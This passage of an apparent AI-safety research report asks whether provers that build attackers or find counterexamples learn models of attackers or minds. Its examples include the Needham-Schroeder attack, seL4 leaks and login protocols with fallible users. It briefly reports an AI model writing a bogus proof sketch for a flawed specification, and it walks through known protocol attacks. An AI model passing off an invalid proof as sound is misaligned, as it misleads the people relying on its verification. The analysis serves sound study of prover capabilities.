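*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) gives a different strongest-attacker result. Its framework for proving that protocols stay secure when they run alongside other protocols compares each real protocol with an ideal way to do the same job. In an ideal sealed-bid auction, for example, the bidders would give their bids to a trustworthy person, who would announce only the winner. A real protocol has no such person. It counts as secure if any damage an adversary can do to it could also be done in the ideal process.

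To make this precise, Canetti adds a machine called the environment, which represents everything outside the protocol run, including other protocols and "human users". The environment chooses the participants' inputs, reads their outputs and can exchange messages with the adversary at any time. It finishes by outputting one bit, its guess about whether it interacted with the real protocol or the ideal process.

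Let Real(A, E) be the probability that environment E outputs 1 when it runs with the real protocol and adversary A. Let Ideal(S, E) be the same probability for the ideal process and an adversary S. The protocol is secure if for every A there is an S such that, for every E,

Real(A, E) ≈ Ideal(S, E).

The sign ≈ means that the difference is negligible, which is to say that it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the security parameter (roughly, the length of the keys) as that parameter grows. All the machines must run in polynomial time. The definition therefore includes people only as part of an arbitrary polynomial-time machine. One environment might represent a gullible bidder and another a suspicious one, but the prover has no reason to tell them apart.

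Canetti then shows that it is enough to consider a single A, which he calls the dummy adversary. It delivers whatever messages the environment tells it to deliver and reports whatever it receives. Herzog (2004), in *Lecture 8*, his notes on a lecture by Canetti, gives a short version of the proof. Write D for the dummy adversary, and suppose somebody has found a simulator S_D, an ideal-process adversary that matches D for every environment. Now take any adversary A and any environment E. Put E and A together and treat the pair as one larger environment, E+A. Also put A and S_D together and treat that pair as one ideal-process adversary, S. Then:

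- Real(A, E) = Real(D, E+A), because D only passes messages between A and the protocol.
- Real(D, E+A) ≈ Ideal(S_D, E+A), because S_D works for every environment, including this one.
- Ideal(S_D, E+A) = Ideal(S, E), because both sides contain the same machines, grouped differently.

So S matches A for every E, and the protocol is secure against A. The proof requires that D only forwards messages, that S_D works for every environment, and that the environment and adversary can communicate freely throughout.

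This result also depends on how the framework counts running time. Canetti requires "balanced" environments, which give the adversary at least as large a budget as all the other machines combined. He acknowledges that earlier versions handled the dummy adversary's running time incorrectly, which made the proof wrong, and credits Ralf Küsters with pointing out the errors. *The IITM Model*, which presents another protocol framework, includes a result on the "Incompleteness of the Dummy Adversary" under a strict limit on running time.

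The result lets a prover treat the adversary A as a relay that makes no decisions. The proof must still cover every attacker, because any strategy A had is now part of the environment, which is still arbitrary.

### A reduction for a simple encryption scheme

Nobody knows how to prove outright that practical encryption is secure. Cryptographers instead assume that some problem is hard and prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve that problem. Such a proof, called a reduction, turns an attacker on the scheme into a solver for the hard problem, so a prover that writes reductions is building attackers.

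Two people share a secret key K, which selects a function F_K that turns any n-bit string into an n-bit string. To encrypt an n-bit message m, the sender picks a random n-bit string r, called a nonce, and sends r together with F_K(r) ⊕ m. The symbol ⊕ means adding the strings bit by bit without carrying, so adding the same string twice cancels it out. F_K(r) masks the message, and the receiver computes F_K(r) and adds it again to recover m.

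The hard problem is to tell whether an unknown function g is F_K with a random key K or a truly random function f. F is pseudorandom if every efficient program that queries g is almost equally likely to output 1 in the two cases. Let δ be the largest difference between these two probabilities that any efficient program can achieve.

Security of the scheme means that ciphertexts don't help anyone tell which message they hide. An attacker A submits up to q pairs of messages of its choice. A hidden coin toss b, made once at the start, decides whether A receives encryptions of the left or the right message in every pair. A then guesses b. Blind guessing is right half the time, so let A's chance of being right be 1/2 + ε. The reduction builds a program B that uses A to recognise the function:

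1. B tosses a coin to choose b, and starts A.
2. Whenever A submits a pair (m₀, m₁), B picks a random nonce r, asks for g(r), and gives A the nonce r together with g(r) ⊕ m_b.
3. When A outputs its guess, B outputs 1 if the guess is b, and 0 if it isn't.

If g is F_K, A receives exactly what the real scheme would send, so B outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + ε.

If g is the random function f and all the nonces differ, every mask is a new random string. Adding a random string to any message gives another random string, so A can do no better than guess. Only a repeated nonce could help A. Two given nonces coincide with probability 1/2^n, and q nonces form q(q−1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any two coincide is less than q²/2^(n+1). Even if A were right every time this happened, B would output 1 with probability at most 1/2 + q²/2^(n+1).

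The two probabilities for B can't differ by more than δ, which gives

ε ≤ δ + q²/2^(n+1).

With 128-bit nonces and q = 2^32, or about four billion messages, the second term is 2^64/2^129 = 2^−65, about 3 × 10^−20. Any attacker with a noticeably better chance than that would let B recognise the function, which the assumption about F rules out.

B calls A as a black box. It answers A's requests and reads A's guess, but never examines A's code or how A reached the guess. Even if A uses brilliant cryptanalysis, B needs only its output, much as a weak chess player can hold their own against a grandmaster in a postal game by relaying moves from another grandmaster. B's code is the same whatever the motives of the person who wrote A.

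The proof does contain some information about an attack. If two messages share a nonce, adding their ciphertexts cancels the masks and leaves the sum of the two messages, which can reveal a lot about both. The proof doesn't need this detail, since it counts every repeated nonce as a win for A. But the term q²/2^(n+1) shows that repeated nonces are the weakness. With 32-bit nonces and everything else unchanged, the term would reach one half after 65,536 messages.

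The scheme has another weakness. An attacker who doesn't know the key can still flip a bit of the masked message in transit, which flips the same bit of the message the receiver recovers. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers every efficient attacker who reads ciphertexts, but not attackers who change them. The usual Dolev-Yao rules don't include bit flipping either, which shows that a symbolic model can leave out something a real attacker can do.

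### Simulators imitate messages

In the simplest cases, a simulator makes up the messages an attacker would have seen, without imitating the attacker's thinking. For the masking scheme, a simulator that doesn't know the message can output a random nonce followed by another random n-bit string. If F is pseudorandom and the nonces don't repeat, no efficient attacker can tell this output from a real encryption. Anything such an attacker could work out from the real ciphertext, it could therefore also have worked out from random bits.

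Simulation is harder in Canetti's definition because the environment can interact with the simulator while the protocol is running. The simulator S can depend on the adversary A and may contain it as a component, but the same S must work for every environment. In the proof for the dummy adversary, S meets this requirement by passing messages in and out of A, without analysing A's goal.

Many older cryptographic proofs use rewinding, in which the simulator runs the attacker to some point, returns it to an earlier state and gives it a different message. Canetti's framework doesn't let the simulator S rewind the environment E, since S can't take back what it has already told E. Rewinding looks much more like studying somebody, because it compares how the same attacker behaves in different situations. But the attacker in the proof is still arbitrary. The prover shows that the procedure works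 however the attacker responds, and doesn't need to run it on a real one.

### Back-translation writes an attacker to order

Programmers usually write in a high-level language, and a compiler translates their work into low-level code. Other low-level code that runs alongside it may be hostile, and may do things that the high-level language forbids, such as jumping into the middle of a procedure. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, study what it would mean for a compiler to protect programs against this. One of their criteria is that every attack on the compiled program must already be possible in the high-level language. Let P be the original program and P↓ its compiled version, and let a trace be the record of events in a run. The criterion is:

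for every program P, every low-level attacker C and every trace t, if C running with P↓ produces t, then some high-level attacker C* running with P also produces t.

If the programmer has shown that P is safe against all high-level attackers, the compiled program is safe against all low-level ones. Proving the criterion requires constructing C*, a step researchers call back-translation.

*Nanopass Back-Translation of Call-Return Trees for Mechanized Secure Compilation Proofs* (Thibault, Lenormand and Hriţcu, 2025) gives an example with two components of one procedure each. In the trace, component 1 calls component 2 with the number 40, component 2 calls back with 41, component 1 returns 42, and component 2 returns 42. The back-translation of component 1 is a procedure with a private counter. The first time it runs, it increases the counter and calls component 2 with 40. The second time, it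 increases the counter again and returns 42.

This attacker only replays the events on the trace, and nothing in it explains why the original attacker sent 40. The method doesn't use the original attacker's code, though some other back-translation methods do. The back-translation in *Robustly Safe Compilation or, Efficient, Provably Secure Compilation* (2018) produces a whole set of high-level attackers, and its correctness theorem states that one of them reproduces the attack, but not which one.

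Confidentiality requires more than one recording, because a leak shows up only when somebody compares runs. For example, the same attacking program might output 0 if the secret is 0 and 1 if the secret is 1. The back-translated attacker must therefore be one program that reproduces both traces. According to Abate and colleagues, a prover may build a separate attacker for every trace under the criterion above, but some stronger criteria require a single attacker that works for all the traces.

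Thibault and colleagues handle any finite set of finite traces by joining them into a tree that branches wherever the program under attack may respond differently. The attacker they construct stores its current position in the tree. When the program returns control, the attacker uses the response to update its position, then makes the move recorded there. The position also shows which programs the attacker could still be facing.

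Keeping track of the position is complicated because the program can call the attacker again before an earlier call has finished. The researchers first tried to do the whole construction and its proof at once, and failed. They succeeded by treating the back-translation essentially as a compiler and splitting it into small passes, each with its own correctness proof. They checked the result in the proof assistant Rocq, but haven't yet mechanized its connection to the larger compiler-security proof they want to use it in.

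### Whether constructing attackers amounts to modeling them

A prover that repeatedly builds attackers learns, to some extent, to think like one. How much it learns depends on what it has to represent.

The prover needs some skills that an attacker would also want. It has to work out what an interface allows an arbitrary program to do, notice when two runs that should match start to differ, and write programs that get a specified result out of another program. Someone good at back-translation would probably learn to write exploits quickly. In this report's terms, these skills amount to knowledge of capability bounds and, to some extent, of attacks.

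However, these proofs don't usually give the prover a working attack. B is useless until somebody supplies an A that breaks the encryption, and if F is a good pseudorandom function, no efficient A can break the encryption. Back-translation also starts from an attack somebody else has made. If the high-level program is secure and the compiler meets the criterion, there is no successful attack to translate.

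We can test whether a proof depends on an attacker's aims or beliefs by changing them and checking whether the proof has to change. Suppose A's author no longer wants to read the messages, only to embarrass the company that sells the software. B runs exactly as before, and ε stays the same if A's code does. A's goal in the game, guessing b, is a rule for scoring its output. The proof also covers programs that play the game badly or don't try to win.

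Beliefs are less clear-cut because of the constructed attacker that moves through a tree. Its stored position records which programs it could still be facing, and it chooses its next move accordingly. One could reasonably call that a very thin kind of belief, and the prover can use it to predict what this attacker will do. It might count as a mind model under a literal reading of the definition. But the prover wrote this attacker itself, from a finite list of events, and this position implies nothing about what the original attacker believed. It also doesn't help predict a person who isn't following the list.

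This matters mainly for a wide ban like Arbital's, which restricts models of any mind, not only human ones. The attackers a prover constructs could in principle be elaborate enough for such a ban to apply, but those in the proofs described here are counters, relays and small programs that track their position in a tree. If a specification explicitly gave attackers beliefs or payoffs, though, a prover would have to reason about those beliefs and payoffs to prove the theorem.

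A prover might still find it useful to imagine an opponent when looking for a proof. Human cryptographers often ask what they would try if they wanted to learn b, and the answer can suggest which event to bound. For the masking scheme, the useful answer is to wait for a repeated nonce. But a prover can get the same answer by asking when two masks are equal, which is a question about F and r.

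## What a failed proof reveals about attacks

The proofs discussed so far have all succeeded, but provers also receive false statements, because designs have flaws and people make mistakes in specifications. A false statement has no proof, but a thorough search can find a counterexample, which is an execution or pair of executions that violates the claimed property. For a security property, the counterexample is an attack on the modeled system.

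The security property that no sequence of operations within the capability bound causes a leak is false exactly when some such sequence does cause one. Looking for a proof and looking for an attack are therefore two ways of settling the same question, and a prover doesn't know at the outset which exists.

### Tools that look for an attack and tools that get stuck

*Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (Cosler, Cremers et al., 2026) explains that Tamarin, a widely used program for verifying security protocols, searches for an attack in order to prove that none exists. For example, to prove that a Dolev-Yao attacker never learns a session key that a client has set up with a server, Tamarin looks for a run in which the client sets up a key and the attacker learns it. It writes down the conditions such a run must meet and splits them into cases that together cover exactly the same runs. If every case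 ends in a contradiction, no such run exists, and the tree of cases is the proof. If one case leads to a consistent run, Tamarin has found what *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025), whose security analysis relies on Tamarin, calls "a counter-example, i.e., an attack on the protocol".

The search may also never end. Tamarin sets no limit on the number of sessions or messages, and no program can decide every question of this kind. Cosler and colleagues trained a neural network to choose Tamarin's next step, and on 16 case studies their system found more proofs automatically than the standard search. Their system counts a case as resolved whether it ends in a contradiction or a consistent run. A system that gets better at finding proofs this way probably gets better at finding attacks too, though that is an inference from the design of the search.

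Model checkers, which systematically explore a model's states, also return a run that violates the property when they find one. ProVerif, another automatic protocol verifier, can often do the same.

In interactive proof systems such as Isabelle and Lean, a person or an AI breaks the theorem into smaller goals and proves them one by one. If the theorem is false, at least one goal has no proof, but the system shows it only as unproved, just as it would show a true goal whose proof needs another lemma.

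A proof may get stuck for reasons unrelated to any attack. Before their integrity proof, Sewell and colleagues had twice tried to show that seL4 follows take-grant, an older mathematical model of how programs pass access rights to each other. Both attempts ran into trouble because of a mismatch between the two descriptions. One seL4 kernel call corresponds to several take-grant steps, and the conditions for the later steps could fail partway through the call. They completed the integrity proof after replacing the comparison with a fixed policy graph.

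AI provers can be slow to notice that a goal is false. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalised statistical learning theory in Lean, describes three false statements that survived several rounds of the AI's own checking. Each time, the AI left the gap in the proof open and proposed increasingly drastic restructuring. Only a human recognised that the statements were false, by constructing explicit counterexamples. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an AI system that switches to looking for a counterexample when its search for a proof stalls. Neither project was about security, but for a security property, searching for a counterexample would mean searching for an attack.

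### A delete call in the two-bit system

The two-bit system was secure because no command let the secret bit affect the public one. Now suppose the secret bit records whether the owner holds a token for some shared object, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The owner's flip command picks up or drops the token. The visitor gets a new command, delete, which gives up the visitor's token. If the owner still holds a token, the object survives and the public bit becomes 0. If the visitor's token was the last one, the system destroys the object and sets the public bit to 1 to report that memory has been freed. To keep the system to two bits, assume that before each delete call the object exists and the visitor has a token for it.

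| State | Owner holds a token | State after the visitor deletes | Visitor then sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | No | 01 | 1 |
| 10 | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| 01 | No | 01 | 1 |
| 11 | Yes | 10 | 0 |

A prover would check the new command with the one-step condition. Take two states that look alike to the visitor. They have the same public bit, but their secret bits, h and h′, may differ. After the delete call, the visitor sees 1 − h in one case and 1 − h′ in the other. The proof needs these to be equal, so it needs

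h = h′,

and nothing in the hypotheses implies this. An interactive proof would get stuck here.

The stuck goal shows which values to try, though it isn't an attack yet. Setting h = 0 and h′ = 1, with the public bit at 0, gives the states 00 and 10. The visitor can't tell these apart before the call, but can afterwards, when they have become 01 and 10.

The prover still has to check that the machine can get into both states. It starts in 00, and one flip by the owner takes it to 10, so it can. In terms of the original definition of noninterference, let w be the sequence in which the owner flips and the visitor then deletes. Then

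see(visitor, w) = 0, but see(visitor, purge(owner, w)) = 1.

The attack takes a single command. The visitor calls delete and looks at the public bit, and a 1 means the owner has no token. If the owner is a malicious program, it can use this to send the visitor one bit per call.

If the owner had no flip command, the secret bit would stay 0. The prover would still get stuck on the same equation, even though no attack would be possible. It could finish only after proving that the bit is always 0.

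One way to close the leak is to create a spare token at the start and put it where neither user can reach it. The visitor's token is then never the last one, so every delete call sets the public bit to 0, and states that looked alike still look alike after the call. But the system can then never reclaim the object's memory through a delete call.

### The channels that the seL4 verifiers found

The toy delete call simplifies a channel in seL4, where the effect of one partition's delete call also depends on which capabilities other partitions hold. Murray and colleagues came across this dependence very early in their confidentiality proof. Until then, nobody had explicitly considered that it might leak information. They write that the proof uncovered many channels, some of which surprised even people who had worked with seL4 for years.

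The theorem closes the deletion channel by assuming that whoever sets up the partitions has put the spare capabilities in a container that no partition can access. The proof then had to show that this assumption was enough.

Interrupts were another channel, because the kernel doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. The verifiers again added an assumption instead of rewriting the code, so the theorem allows only the timer's interrupt. Programs therefore have to keep checking their devices, which is common practice in kernels of this kind.

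The channels that took the most work came from choices that the kernel's abstract specification left open. For example, a specification might allow a call to return any free slot, while the C code always returns the one released most recently. A program that can see which slot it got may then learn something about what other programs have been doing. The specification doesn't describe how the code chooses, so a prover working from it can tell only that several results are possible. Nonleakage forbids such open choices wherever a user program can see the result, because an implementation could base the choice on a secret.

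Murray and colleagues dealt with these cases by adding detail to the specification until it determined the visible results, then repairing the earlier correctness and integrity proofs. Making the specification more deterministic took about 23 person-months, almost as long as the security proofs.

They had known about some other problems from the start. The original scheduler didn't isolate partitions, so they replaced it with one that gives each partition fixed turns, which took about two person-months. The only other change to the C code was a minor one that made verification easier. One kind of message channel, in which the sender waits for the receiver, also lets information flow both ways. They counted that flow as permitted and proved that it doesn't leak to anyone else.

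The verifiers tried to prove that information could not get out of a seL4 partition, and in doing so they learned of several ways it could. An AI prover that got stuck in the same places would have the same clues.

The integrity proof revealed much less about attacks. Sewell and colleagues spent about ten person-months on it, found no integrity violations, and didn't have to change the code or the specification. An earlier proof had already exposed a small number of access control violations. These came from capability rights that made little sense, such as read-only access to a thread, and the developers had removed them. The integrity proof did lead the team back to one known weakness, a shortcut for calling a server that gives the client so much authority over the server that the two have to count as a single component. How much a prover learns about attacks thus depends a good deal on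 how many flaws are left when it starts.

### The attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published protocols that let two parties on a network establish who they are talking to. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, explains that people who analyse such protocols usually assume perfect encryption, because they are looking for attacks that bypass it.

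In the public-key version, anybody can encrypt a message for Bob, but only Bob can decrypt it. Write {m}Bob for a message m encrypted in this way. Alice and Bob each choose a new nonce for the run, called Na and Nb. If each already has the other's public key, the protocol consists of three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob {Na, Alice}Bob.
2. Bob sends Alice {Na, Nb}Alice.
3. Alice sends Bob {Nb}Bob.

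When Na comes back in the second message, Alice seems entitled to conclude that she has reached Bob, since only he could have decrypted the first message. Bob seems entitled to conclude the same about Alice when he gets Nb back.

In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe (1996) modeled the protocol and an intruder in FDR, a model checker. The intruder has much the same powers as the Dolev-Yao attacker and is also an ordinary user of the network, so other users may contact him.

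FDR confirmed that Alice completes a session with Bob only if Bob took part. It then checked whether Bob completes a session with Alice only if Alice was trying to reach Bob, and returned a run in which she wasn't. If we call the intruder Ivan, the run goes like this:

1. Alice starts a session with Ivan and sends him {Na, Alice}Ivan.
2. Ivan decrypts this, encrypts the contents for Bob, and sends {Na, Alice}Bob under Alice's name.
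3. Bob replies with {Na, Nb}Alice. Ivan intercepts the reply but can't read it.
4. Ivan forwards it to Alice unchanged, as if it were his own reply. It contains Na, so it is just what she expects from him.
5. Alice decrypts it and sends Nb back to Ivan in the message {Nb}Ivan.
6. Ivan now knows Nb, and sends Bob {Nb}Bob.

Bob has completed a session with someone he believes is Alice, but Alice never tried to contact him. Ivan got her to decrypt Bob's message for him just by following the protocol with her, without anyone breaking any encryption.

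Lowe repaired the protocol by putting Bob's name inside the second message, which becomes {Na, Nb, Bob}Alice. At step 4, Alice expects Ivan's name there, so she stops. The model checker FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in a small system with one initiator and one responder, each with a single nonce. That result doesn't rule out an attack in a bigger system, so Lowe proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on the small one.

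Nobody had noticed the flaw for 17 years, and someone had even published an incorrect proof that the protocol was secure. Another publication reported the attack before the FDR analysis appeared. The analysis therefore shows that a mechanical search can find this attack from the rules alone, but not that the search found it before a person did.

In Isabelle, the same flaw produces a stuck goal. When one tries to prove that Nb stays secret, one case remains, in which Alice has started a run with a dishonest participant and somebody has then sent her the message containing Na and Nb. Finishing the proof requires showing that these events can't all happen. Somebody may spend a long time looking for a missing lemma before realising that they can, which more or less amounts to finding the attack. Once the second message includes Bob's name, the events contradict each other and the proof succeeds.

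### AI systems that look for counterexamples

Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes trials from the first half of 2026 with software for the Monad blockchain. The central property was that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fee when executed. As of June 2026, a transaction that couldn't pay would halt the chain, so anyone able to reproduce a counterexample could potentially bring down the network.

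One bug was in the C++ code that checks balances. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find the bug when the company gave it the code and the design document. When it was given a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch, it wrote a bogus one. It found the bug when it was explicitly asked for a counterexample to the specification.

Another bug was in an early design for letting users change the balance they keep in reserve. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 devised its own version of this design and proved that version sound. It noticed that the original was more permissive, but not that it was flawed. When the company asked for a counterexample to the original, the model found one on its first attempt. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 missed this bug in an ordinary review and found it while attempting a formal proof. In June, Opus 4.8 found it without attempting one.

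Category Labs ran these trials on its own software and says the sample is too small for definite conclusions. The later models may also have seen earlier discussions of the design in training. The most useful observation may be that AI agents often spend days trying to prove a false statement, then find a counterexample right away when asked for one. The company now asks for counterexamples first, fixes the design, asks again, and only then tries to prove the theorem. If others adopt this routine, provers will regularly search for attacks, even when every theorem they finally prove is true.

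*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) took automation further by using AI agents to write formal specifications of existing system code and check them with a model checker. The agents found 249 bugs across 48 open-source systems, but that count includes bugs an attacker couldn't use.

### What a prover has learned when it finds an attack

Like the zlib proof, these trials used general-purpose models, so they are no evidence about a prover trained without human text. FDR is better evidence because it had no training data. It found the attack on Needham-Schroeder by working through the rules for messages, so finding an attack doesn't require a model of minds.

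The attack looks like a deception because it leaves Bob with a false belief about who is on the other end. In the model, that belief is a label that Bob's program emits at a certain step, which Lowe describes as the responder "thinking" that it is in a run with Alice. The program would emit the label whatever a human Bob suspected.

Somebody could still use the counterexample, which lists each message, who sends it and in what order. That is most of what a programmer would need to carry out the attack, but it reveals nothing about attackers.

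The list doesn't include how to get Alice to contact Ivan, which is how the attack begins. In the model, any user may start a session with any other, so the attack can include this step without any reason for Alice to take it. A real Ivan would have to wait for Alice to get in touch or talk her into it, and a mind model would help him with that in a way the counterexample doesn't. Programs can carry out some attacks without anybody's cooperation, and for those a counterexample from a faithful model may be all an attacker needs.

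### Whether an attack on the model works on the real system

One could reply that a prover only attacks a model. Such attacks do sometimes fail on the real system. Cosler and colleagues note that when Tamarin returns a counterexample, the user has to work out whether the protocol is flawed or the model or property contains a mistake.

There is also a more systematic reason. The seL4 verifiers connect the C code to the abstract specification by proving refinement, which means that everything the code can do is something the specification allows:

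behaviors of the code ⊆ behaviors of the specification.

Murray and colleagues chose a form of nonleakage that carries over from the specification to the code under this relation. An attack doesn't carry over automatically, because the specification may allow behavior that the code never shows. If the specification lets a call return any free slot, a prover can construct an attack in which the choice of slot depends on a secret. Someone would have to check the real kernel's code to learn whether it chooses slots that way.

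Other simplifications make an attack found in the model more likely to work in practice. The model of Needham-Schroeder treats encryption as unbreakable, which favors the defender. Ivan succeeds anyway, so a stronger cipher wouldn't stop him. An attack that succeeds in a model where the attacker has fewer powers than a real one has a good chance of succeeding in practice, provided the model describes the system's own behavior correctly.

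The record of these tools suggests that the reply has limited force. According to *MASTA* (2026), which describes AI agents that write Tamarin models, Tamarin has found attacks in TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, in the EMV standard for card payments, and in the authentication protocol for 5G phones. A prover that sees only formal text can't test its counterexamples on a real system, so it can't tell which ones work. But anyone who reads its output and has a copy of the software can test them, which is usually much easier than finding the attack.

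A prover also misses attacks that depend on differences between the model and the system. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, which means running it on many unusual inputs. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs rely on, and the proof didn't cover that code. A prover would not have found this bug however long it worked on the theorem about zlib.

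## Security specifications that describe what people believe and want

The seL4 theorems leave out why anyone would want a secret, and Lowe's model of Needham-Schroeder leaves out how Ivan gets Alice to contact him. Some security properties have to account for people's behavior and motives. A bank's login depends on customers reading the screen, and a voter who has sold her vote may want to cheat the buyer. Researchers have written formal specifications for such cases, with formulas that represent beliefs, payoffs, mistakes and lies.

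When a prover works on one of these specifications, its task may already include a model of a mind. But the prover may only have to apply fixed rules to formulas about people, without predicting a person, which would take some knowledge of how people think or behave.

### "Believes" in a logic of authentication

*A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1990) sets out rules for checking authentication protocols such as Needham-Schroeder. Its central formula is "P believes X", where P is a person, a computer or a service. The formula means that P believes X, or would be entitled to believe it, and that P may act as though X is true.

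Suppose a trusted server sends Alice a key K for talking to Bob. The server encrypts the message under another key, which it shares with Alice. The message contains a timestamp and the statement that K is a good key for Alice and Bob. The analysis starts by assuming that Alice believes three things: the shared key is good, the timestamp is fresh, and the server is an authority on keys. The rules then give:

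1. Alice sees a message under the shared key, so Alice believes the server said that K is good.
2. The timestamp is fresh, so the whole message is fresh, and Alice believes the server believes that K is good.
3. The server is an authority on keys, so Alice believes that K is good.

Each rule depends only on the form of the formulas, so the derivation would still work if "has on its list" replaced "believes" throughout, even though the second line sounds like one mind thinking about another. The original semantics was nearly that literal. According to *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication* (Abadi and Tuttle, 1991), each principal's state included an explicit set of formulas, and the principal believed whatever was in that set. Unlike a person, a principal also can't drop a belief during a run of the protocol.

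Later researchers wanted a better account of what the formulas mean. Abadi and Tuttle treat belief as a form of knowledge limited by the principal's resources, and Halpern, van der Meyden and Pucella (2017), in *An Epistemic Foundation for Authentication Logics*, translate belief into a form of probabilistic knowledge. Definitions of this type are more sophisticated than a list, but they contain no psychology. They are usually based on what holds in every state that the principal can't tell apart from the real one, much as seL4's nonleakage compares states that look alike.

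The logic contains even less about attackers. Burrows and colleagues follow the beliefs of trustworthy parties and don't try to handle an untrustworthy one, so the logic doesn't cover Ivan, a legitimate user who cheats. Before the proof starts, someone has to interpret the protocol by replacing each message with a formula that captures its intent, which takes an understanding of the protocol but hardly any of people. A developer who withheld these specifications because of the word "believes" would lose a method that has exposed serious errors in published protocols, without keeping any knowledge of minds out of the prover.

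### Users who make mistakes

A protocol for secure web browsing ends at the browser, but an attack may succeed because of what the user does next. Carl Ellison used the word "ceremony" for a protocol together with whatever its designers left out, including its users. Researchers have since built formal models of ceremonies. For example, *Nothing is Out-of-Band* describes a single framework for protocols and ceremonies and applies it to a short voting ceremony.

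In *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016) added fallible users to the protocol verifier Tamarin. They define a human error as any departure from the person's role in the protocol, and deliberately ignore the person's intentions and reasons. Their "untrained human" has a list of labelled values, such as a password, and may at any time make up a new value, send any value to anyone, or accept whatever anyone sends. This model covers every user, careful or gullible, just as the unspecified program in the seL4 proofs covers every program.

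No protocol can keep a secret that such a user knows, since an attacker can ask for it. Basin and colleagues therefore add guidelines that rule out some of the behavior. One is never to send a value with a certain label, and another is to send it only to a particular trusted party over a confidential channel. Others are to refuse any value with a certain label, or to compare each value received under that label with the one the user had at the start. In Tamarin, a guideline is an axiom that discards every run in which the user breaks it.

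They tried this on MP-Auth, a login protocol for someone whose phone is trustworthy but whose computer an attacker may control. Tamarin proved the login secure for a user who follows the protocol exactly, but found an attack in which an untrained user types the password into the computer instead of the phone. Once the user followed the guideline of giving the password only to the phone, Tamarin again proved the login secure.

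Approving a bank transfer was harder to protect. The phone displays the transfer and the user presses OK, so an attacker can submit a different transfer and rely on the user not reading it. No combination of the four guidelines prevents this. The researchers changed the protocol so that the phone also displays a code that the user has to type in. The user now has to look at the screen, but can still copy the code without checking the transfer above it.

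They also extended several other login protocols to carry transactions. The table shows whether the server can be sure that a transaction came from the user, assuming the attacker controls the computer.

| Protocol | User follows it exactly | User may do anything | User may do anything, but compares the displayed transaction with the intended one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP-Auth with an OK button | Yes | No | No |
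| MP-Auth with a code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cronto, transaction version | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google 2-Step | Yes | No | Yes |
| One-time password by text message | Yes | No | Yes |
| Phoolproof | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Phoolproof does best because the user enters the transaction on the phone, which signs it before the computer can change it. An earlier comparison rated Cronto and Phoolproof equal in every security category. If developers withheld specifications of this type, they could no longer find such differences by proof and would have to assume that customers never make mistakes.

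Each of these proofs covers all the behavior that the guidelines don't rule out, so none requires a forecast of what a customer will do. A proof holds whether one customer in ten presses OK without reading or nine in ten do. *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* similarly arranges combinations of human threats in a lattice and checks the security properties against each combination.

A failed proof reveals more. Kumar and Garrabrant worried that a system with a psychological model could infer which mistakes people might make. Tamarin has no psychological model, but its counterexamples identify the mistakes that would let an attacker in. They don't show how likely a person is to make such a mistake or how to induce it. Basin and colleagues include a little of that information in their prose, reporting that people are bad at spotting phishing sites even when experimenters tell them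 to look. A prover given only the formulas would not receive this information.

Basin and colleagues acknowledge that most people don't fit their types neatly, and that a realistic model would combine the mistakes of people who know the protocol with the guidelines followed by people who don't. Such a model could still list what may go wrong without giving probabilities. Adding estimates of how often tired or frightened customers skip a check would begin to bring real psychology into the specification.

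### Voters who deceive a coercer

In an online election, a coercer can demand that a voter hand over her voting key, vote a certain way or abstain. In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson call a scheme coercion-resistant if the coercer can't tell whether she obeyed. She can then deceive him and vote as she likes.

Their scheme gives each voter a secret credential at registration. Every ballot contains an encrypted credential, and the officials who count the votes compare it with an encrypted list without learning whose it is. They discard ballots with invalid credentials. A voter under pressure gives the coercer a fake credential, which looks genuine to him, and casts her real vote at another time. The scheme relies on a registration channel that the coercer can't tap and an anonymous channel for voting. It also assumes that he isn't watching her constantly.

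The definition turns the deception into a game. The coercer chooses a target, whom we can call Carol, and the vote she would like to cast. A hidden coin toss then decides what she does:

- If she evades, she casts that vote and gives the coercer a fake key.
- If she submits, she gives him her real key and doesn't vote.

The other honest voters cast ballots drawn from a probability distribution D. The coercer may post ballots of his own, sees the result and guesses the coin. Let Real be his chance of guessing right. Let Ideal be the corresponding chance in an imaginary election where he learns only the final tally and can't misuse anybody's key. The scheme is coercion-resistant if, for every efficient coercer and every D,

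|Real − Ideal| is negligible.

D represents what the coercer knows about how other people intend to vote, so the specification contains one person's beliefs about other people's intentions. The locker thief's guess about how swimmers choose their combinations had the same structure. But the definition covers every D, so a prover can leave D as a variable without knowing anything about voters.

The coercer's knowledge affects how well Carol can hide her disobedience. Suppose people in a referendum can only vote yes or stay at home, and the coercer has ordered Carol to stay at home. If he knows that exactly 100 other people will vote, he can tell from a tally of 101 that she voted too. Juels and colleagues point out that no scheme can prevent this.

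If only one other person might vote, with probability one half, the tally is 0 or 1 when Carol obeys and 1 or 2 when she votes. If the coercer sees 0 or 2, he knows whether she obeyed. Half the time he sees 1 and has to guess, so he is right with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. With 100 such voters, his best chance of being right is about 54%. A coercion-resistant scheme reduces his chance to these figures but no lower.

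The proof is a reduction based on a hard problem called decisional Diffie-Hellman. As with the encryption scheme, the attacker's motives don't matter to the proof. The proof doesn't cover a voter whose blush gives her away when she hands over the fake key, because the definition assumes that she can lie convincingly.

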